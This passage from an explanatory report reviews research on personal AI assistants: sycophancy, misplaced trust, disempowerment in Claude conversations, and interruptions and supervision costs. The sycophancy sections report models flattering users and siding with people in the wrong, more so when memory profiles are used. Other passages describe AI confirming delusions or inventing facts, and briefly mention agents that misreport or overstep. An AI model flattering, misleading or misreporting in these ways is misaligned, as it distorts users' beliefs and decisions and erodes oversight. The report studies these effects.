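When the researchers reminded participants before every question of the money at stake, those with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% for people with the same stakes and no AI. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared on screen unrequested, as it does in a morning briefing. For a personal decision, "I don't know" can be the best answer for now. If Anna's assistant immediately recommends taking a new job, she may not give herself the week she needs to find out what she thinks.

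*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn from experience. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on science and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In the conversations meant to build its reputation, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

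When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as the helpful one (38%). Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more cautious only when they saw it make mistakes.

Feedback probably caused most of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The experiment introduced pay and feedback together, so its results can't separate their effects, but money alone had modest effects in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, while feedback had large ones in Jones and colleagues'.

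Anna gets this kind of feedback on appointments but rarely on priorities. She could use the assistant for years without learning how good its advice on priorities is, and its record with appointments may lead her to trust that advice too much.

### Assistants that agree with their users

Jones and colleagues also analysed how the AI argued, and found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is hard to detect in personal matters, where the user has no correct answer to check against and often wants to be right.

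Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models disagreed in 51% of cases.

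Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up either to affirm the user's actions or not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a made-up conflict and a single AI reply, and the effects were larger (2.0 and 1.5 points).

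In both experiments, people rated the affirming AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this willingness, which is weaker than dependence as defined here because nobody tested how people would manage without the AI. The experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, but some people may have apologised the next day anyway.

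Cheng and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the effect. The affirming AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view. If Anna misses her brother's birthday because of work and complains that he is annoyed with her, a reply can be kind and accurate about her workload without mentioning how he might feel.

#### What memory adds

Persistent memory gives an assistant more information about its user, which should help it give relevant advice but may also make it more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent it an average of about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had blamed the writer, as in Cheng and colleagues' posts. A reply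 counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

The models answered without background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model extracted from that history. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without background and the change in percentage points with each kind of background.

| Model | No background (%) | Full history | Memory profile |
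|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in less than a third of cases without a memory profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. The profile contained less information than the full history, so knowing more about the user can't fully explain the increase. The researchers supplied the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they think the instruction may have mattered more than the facts. Some models even became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

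These results don't show that every assistant with a memory flatters its user. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, so they built their own memory profiles. All five models are also old by late-2026 standards, and GPT 5.1, the newest, showed no significant change. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested three popular memory systems across several sessions, also concludes that such systems may increase sycophancy.

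Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political issues and had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. The match became closer only when the model had correctly inferred the students' views. Some of this mirroring is desirable in a ranking of Anna's priorities, since the ranking should reflect what she cares about. It becomes sycophancy when the assistant leaves out something she would want to know, such as that she has cancelled on her brother three times.

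### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for it in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. This differs from losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered in this sense. A person who keeps every skill can still be disempowered, for example by sending a message that doesn't express what they think.

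A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion potential is high when the AI confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact.
- Value judgement distortion potential is high when a user leaves moral verdicts to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential is high when a user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner.

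Claude models rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of these. They rated reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings on the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The risk varied a lot by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate. Anna's questions about whether to visit her father or how to answer her brother are about relationships, the riskiest of these three subjects.

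Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found evidence of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the AI drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

#### How users rated these conversations

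To find out whether users disliked such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 others that people had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. But the share was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had acted or judged against their own values.

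This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer an AI that takes their side. It also means companies can't rely on ratings to find the problem, because users mostly complain about the harms they notice. Training a model to win approval could make the problem worse. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that companies use in training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

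#### What the records leave out

The researchers examined each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time, so their records can't show how many people were affected by severe reality distortion or whether anyone became more reliant on Claude. If the severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a day would have almost three a year, but the cases are probably concentrated among fewer people, some of them in crisis.

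Conversation records also miss most of what happens after the chat ends. A user who regrets a message may never return to say so, so the counts of actual harm are too low. But the records also can't show what the person would have done without Claude. Some of those who regretted a message Claude drafted might have written a crueller one themselves.

The ratings are approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale. A conversation rated "moderate" could often have been rated "mild", which would have excluded it from the headline figures.

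The examples of severe dependency include users who asked "should I shower or eat first" or wrote that their brain "cannot hold structure alone". Some of these people were in distress and had turned away from other support. But an arbitrary answer may be what someone with ADHD needs when they get stuck on the order of ordinary tasks, because either order is fine and the difficulty is starting. To judge such a case, we would have to know whether the person got on with the day or came back five minutes later with the next question.

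### Ranking priorities and drafting a hard message

Suppose Anna asks her assistant to plan a weekend in October. She has a report due on Monday, and her brother's birthday is on Saturday, three hours away by train. The assistant puts the report first and offers to write to her brother.

Part of this ranking rests on facts that Anna can check, such as the deadline and the length of the journey. The rest depends on how much the birthday matters to her, which the assistant may have judged from her behaviour. If it treats her past choices as her preferences, it will rate birthdays as less important to her each time she misses one, even though she might want to break that habit.

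Dolan reports that Shaw advises people to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. This is sensible but may not be enough. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues answered every question themselves before the conversation, yet an AI that was always wrong still persuaded them about half the time when they got no feedback. If Anna wrote her answer down first, she could at least see that she had changed her mind and ask herself why.

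Anna can also ask in ways that may make the assistant less likely to agree with her. She could use a chat without memory, or describe the conflict as if it were someone else's, since Jain and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person. She could also ask what her brother would say about the plan, because Cheng and colleagues' affirming AI tended to leave out the other person's point of view. Neither team tested these as remedies, so they are reasonable guesses.

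The message to her brother needs more care than the weekend's plan, because she can't take it back. A draft can help if she knows what she wants to say but can't find the words. If she hasn't decided whether to go, she can approve a polished apology in two seconds and settle the matter without thinking it through. She would do better to decide first, perhaps by calling him, and then ask for help with the wording.

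## Attention: field studies of email, interruptions and supervising agents

An assistant can free up Anna's time by taking over routine work, but it can also interrupt her with messages and give her new work when she has to check what it has done. She could save an hour on email and still end the day more distracted than before. Most field studies measure only one of these three effects, and nearly all were done in workplaces.

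### Email in the Copilot trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the time AI frees up. It reports a randomised trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Between September 2023 and October 2024, about half of the workers got a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into Outlook, Teams and Word. In Outlook, it could summarise long email threads, pick out messages that needed a reply and draft answers. Using it was optional. Microsoft's software recorded what workers did for up to 24 weeks, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory.

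The table shows average hours per week before the trial and the changes that Copilot caused.

| Activity | Before | Change, everyone given a licence | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |

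The average person with a licence saved about 15 minutes per working day on email, and regular users saved about 43. They replied to about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved time by neglecting people.

The estimate of 3.6 hours for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, assumes that a licence saved no time for people who used Copilot less. If those people also saved a few minutes, the real figure is lower. The software counted only time spent with emails open. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week, but they may have spent some of the time saved reading Copilot's summaries instead.

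Dillon and colleagues call the 30-minute blocks "concentration time", but the blocks only show that someone wasn't using email, so an hour in a meeting would count too. Part of the increase is automatic, since less email leaves more time without it. Regular users cut email during working hours by about 2.7 hours a week (3.56 minus 0.83) but gained 4.0 hours of long blocks. The extra 1.2 hours or so presumably came from short gaps that joined up once people dealt with email in fewer sittings. Copilot therefore made the working day less fragmented, but we don't know whether people concentrated better.

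Meetings may have stayed the same because people need others' cooperation to shorten them, but can change how they handle email on their own. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon and colleagues suggest another reason. If automatic summaries make meetings more useful, people may move more work into them.

Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and automatic records leave less room for bias than a survey would. A bigger limitation here is that Copilot mostly helped when someone asked. It didn't text people during the day or wait for permission to cancel a dentist's appointment. Agents that do these things may save more time than Copilot did, but reading their texts and approving their actions also takes time.

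### What fills the freed time

Microsoft's records don't show what people did with the time they saved. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that people with AI tools often take on more work. Ye spent eight months regularly observing employees at an American technology company and did more than 40 interviews, according to Laura Counts's interview with Ye. The company offered AI subscriptions to all 200 employees but didn't require anyone to use AI, ITPro reports.

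Employees began doing tasks that a colleague would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work spread into what had been breaks. They also kept several tasks going at once, and some ran multiple agents in the background while they did something else. Ye was most surprised by the contrast in how people described their work. They felt momentum while prompting, but when they looked back on their work more broadly, some felt busier and less able to disconnect.

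This seems to conflict with the Copilot trial, where people spent less time on email outside working hours. Both results could be right. Most people in the trial had at most one close colleague with a licence, so their teams had little reason to expect more from them. At the company Ye studied, everyone had access, so expectations could rise for everyone. The trial also didn't measure total working time.

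Ranganathan and Ye studied only one company and had no comparison group. A young technology company might have become busier anyway, and its employees may be unusually keen to try new tools. Ye says poorer judgement and more errors can follow over time. The study is good evidence that AI can intensify work and of how this happens, but it doesn't show how often.

Something similar could happen at home. If Anna can start a comparison of holiday flats with one sentence, she may start five and then have five shortlists to read. *Doom Researching* describes a version of this in which people keep asking AI for more explanations and plans without deciding or finishing anything. Its author, Santosh Premi Adhikari, noticed the habit while writing a thesis. The paper has no data on how common the habit is.

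#### "AI brain fry"

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers about this kind of strain, which they call "AI brain fry". Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the researchers asked whether people had ever become mentally tired from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could handle. Someone who had felt this only once could answer yes. Answering yes also meant blaming AI for the tiredness, and people may not be able to judge the cause.

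Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight put 14% more mental effort into their work and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text that a model has written, as opposed to letting an agent complete administrative tasks. People reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more.

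These are associations from a single survey, based on people's own ratings. A chaotic job may both exhaust someone and lead them to use four tools, so the number of tools could be a result of the overload. A chaotic job could also explain why more of those with brain fry intended to quit (34%, compared with 25% of other workers).

BCG could also profit from the study's results, though that doesn't make them wrong. It sells advice on how to reorganise companies, and Julie Bedard, a BCG partner who co-wrote the study, recommends redesigning roles and training staff. Axios reports that the researchers also say AI can reduce the strain when it replaces routine or repetitive tasks. Personal organisation involves many such tasks, so Anna may benefit as long as she doesn't have to read everything the assistant produces.

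### Choosing when to interrupt

People mind interruptions less between tasks. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people did ordinary work such as editing text. Compared with working undisturbed, they felt more frustrated and rushed when notifications arrived at random moments, but not when notifications arrived only between tasks.

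A field study of an AI assistant found a similar pattern. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional programmers an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. Over five days it made 229 offers, or about three per person per day. Programmers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed their changes (recorded a finished piece of work). They dismissed 62% of the offers that came in the middle of a task, after they had declined one of the assistant's edits.

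Kuo and colleagues didn't assign the timing at random, and the offers differed in more than timing. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want another suggestion, whatever the timing. The programmers also needed less time to interpret unrequested suggestions than answers they had asked for (45 seconds versus 101), but they may have asked about harder problems.

A better test of timing would keep the message the same and change only when it arrives. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites interviews with 24 programmers who found the same suggestion helpful at a natural pause and disruptive while they were writing code. *FLUID* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison, in which three raters judged spoken instructions for tasks such as making coffee, with the wording fixed and the starting time varied. The raters weren't being interrupted in their own work, so they could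 judge only whether a moment seemed suitable.

An assistant can also interrupt less often when its user ignores it. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) describes a programming assistant that 18 students tried. It offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity. Each time the student ignored the offer and stayed inactive, it waited 30 seconds longer before the next one. It also offered help at other points, such as when a student finished a block of code. A personal assistant would have more trouble finding the right moment, because it may not be able to tell whether Anna is idle, thinking or with her father.

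A small trial suggests that notifications sent at a predictable time might work about as well as those timed by an assistant's guess. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* reports the trial, in which 77 people used a stress-management app. Some got notifications that a learning system timed using the phone's sensors, and others got them daily within set periods. The sensor-based timing made no meaningful difference to how people responded, though the trial didn't measure attention.

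### Batches instead of a constant stream

Fitz and colleagues tested predictable delivery directly. They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India and, after a week of normal use, randomly assigned each to one of four notification schedules for two weeks. One group received notifications as usual, another every hour, a third at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., and the fourth not at all. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages.

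The table shows average daily ratings from 1 to 7, along with how often people unlocked their phones.

| Measure | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
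| Phone unlocks | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day found it easier to concentrate than those who got them as normal. They also reported less stress and rated themselves as more productive (4.9 against 4.4), though the paper's abstract mistakenly says they reported lower productivity. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear benefit. Turning notifications off altogether didn't significantly improve concentration, and it made people more anxious.

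The benefits are plausible but uncertain. Fitz and colleagues analysed only people who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys, which excluded 31% of those who started. They compared the groups on about 30 measures without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one or two differences could be due to chance. People rated their own attention, and those who received notifications in three batches found it easier to concentrate, but the groups did not differ in how distracted they felt. The team acknowledges in *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* that it collected no objective measures of learning, such as memory tests.

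For an AI assistant, these results favour a daily briefing, perhaps with one or two updates, over a message whenever something comes up. A job that checks Anna's affairs every 30 minutes is harmless if it usually ends without messaging her, but if it often sends a message, her day will look more like the hourly group's. The briefing also has to replace the alerts from her email, calendar and to-do list, or it will only add another message.

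On the batching schedule that worked best, a 2 p.m. reminder about Anna's dentist appointment would reach her at 3 p.m., when she should already be there. It would make sense to let the assistant interrupt her only for things that will be too late by the next briefing. That rule is easy to apply to appointments, but the assistant would have to judge how urgent an email from her brother is, and people in the experiment worried more about missing important notifications when they got them in batches.

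Better delivery can solve only part of the problem, because people also interrupt themselves. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites observations by Gloria Mark and colleagues in which office workers initiated about 49% of their attention switches themselves. An assistant that is always available in a messaging app gives Anna another reason to switch. She might remember an errand while working on a report, open the app to tell the assistant about it and see three messages from friends.

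### Supervising several agents

When an agent needs approval, Anna has to judge its work rather than just read a message, as she would with an alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as demanding because the person has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan and past actions, then anticipate what could go wrong with the next step. Current interfaces give little help with this. If Anna has been thinking about something else, she has to reconstruct all of it before she can give a sensible answer.

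In *The AI chaos beast in your head*, the software developer Elio Struyf (2026) describes how such work built up. He used to write stray ideas in a paper notebook and go back to his code. Now he starts an agent on the idea, because that is quicker than writing it down, and he sometimes has four or five running. One evening he found an agent he had forgotten on his laptop, still waiting for his input, and had to work out why he had started it. He also says his hours of deep focus have become fragmented, much as Jozefiak described switching between projects more often with his agent.

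As Struyf's story shows, a person can leave a note in a notebook for a month, but an agent comes back with a result to check or a question to answer. Someone who uses agents as a second brain, to get ideas out of their head, may therefore have more to keep track of by the afternoon.

Struyf's account is limited evidence of harm. He didn't measure his attention, and he noticed the problem during two weeks of cycling, when most people would feel calmer. He also mentions pressure from project managers, which may have tired him as much as the agents did. Not everyone agrees that working this way is bad for concentration. *Why working with AI agents is so tiring* (2026) argues that moving between agents isn't ordinary multitasking and compares it to being a head chef. The comparison works when the agents can carry on alone and the person knows what each is doing, but neither was true of the agent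 Struyf forgot.

#### One day with six alerts and three agents

Supervising an assistant uses up some of the time it saves. Suppose Anna's assistant saves her 43 minutes a day, the figure for regular Copilot users. It also sends her six alerts, which take half a minute each to read. Three agents need her approval: one has drafted replies to her email, one has rearranged her week and one proposes switching her insurance. Checking each takes five minutes. The reading and checking take 18 minutes (6 × 0.5 + 3 × 5), so the assistant saves her 25 minutes overall.

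She also needs time to get back into what she was doing. If there are n interruptions and each costs r minutes of refocusing, her net saving in minutes is

43 − 18 − nr

Estimates of the recovery time r vary widely. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which a notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. Business Insider's *Smartphone notifications are becoming dangerous* repeats a popular claim that recovering from a distraction can take nearly 25 minutes. The two figures probably measure different things, since the longer one may include other useful work done before returning to the original task.

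The table compares a day on which Anna is interrupted nine times with one on which she reads all the alerts in one briefing and handles the approvals together in a second sitting.

| Refocusing time per interruption | Net minutes, nine interruptions | Net minutes, two sittings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | +24 | +25 |
| 2 minutes | +7 | +21 |
| 5 minutes | −20 | +15 |
| 25 minutes | −200 | −25 |

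With nine interruptions, Anna loses time overall if refocusing takes more than about 2.8 minutes each time (25 divided by 9). With two sittings, the limit rises to 12.5 minutes each time. If the assistant saved her only 15 minutes, the average for people with a Copilot licence, she would lose time overall even if refocusing took none.

Batching doesn't shorten the checks, which take up 15 of the 18 minutes. If each check took 15 minutes, she would spend more time supervising than the assistant saved. Approving everything at a glance would still take time, and it wouldn't protect her from an agent that misreports or oversteps.

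She would do better to approve fewer things and check those properly. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 50 and a five-minute check always catches it, checking saves time only if she would lose more than 250 minutes to the mistake. She could easily lose that much to a mistake in switching insurance, but probably not to one in rearranging her week, provided the agent only moves entries in her own calendar and she can undo the changes.

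The calculation counts only minutes. An hour of unbroken work on a difficult report may be worth more to Anna than six spare periods of ten minutes, which is another reason to group the approvals. But if the assistant frees her from worrying about her errands all day, she benefits even when it saves no time.

### After months of use

These findings don't show whether months with a personal assistant would change Anna's ability to concentrate. No study appears to have measured sustained attention, the ability to stay focused on one task for a long time, after such a period. Dillon and colleagues tracked people's software use for about six months, and Ye studied a company for eight months through observation and interviews, but neither appears to have measured sustained attention. *Precision Proactivity* (2025) notes that little systematic work exists even on how extended use of assistants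 that speak up unprompted affects mental load.

The closest comparison is with phones. Georgetown University's *Digital Detoxes Work. Here’s What Reduced Screen Time Can Do For You* reports that reducing screen time can significantly improve attention spans. It isn't clear whether AI assistants reduce or increase screen time, since they could handle errands that people would otherwise do on their phones, but could also keep sending them things to look at.

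Like Di Santi and Florida, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) favours testing people periodically, for instance on short tasks without AI. The three-month trial of planning and reminders proposed earlier could include such a test of attention. In the first and last weeks, participants could watch a screen for 20 minutes and press a key whenever a rare target appeared, once in a quiet room and once with their phones beside them and alerts on. If people who had used an agent did worse only with their phones beside them, the alerts would be the likely cause, and those people could change their alert settings. If they also did worse in the quiet room, they might have lost some of their ability to concentrate.
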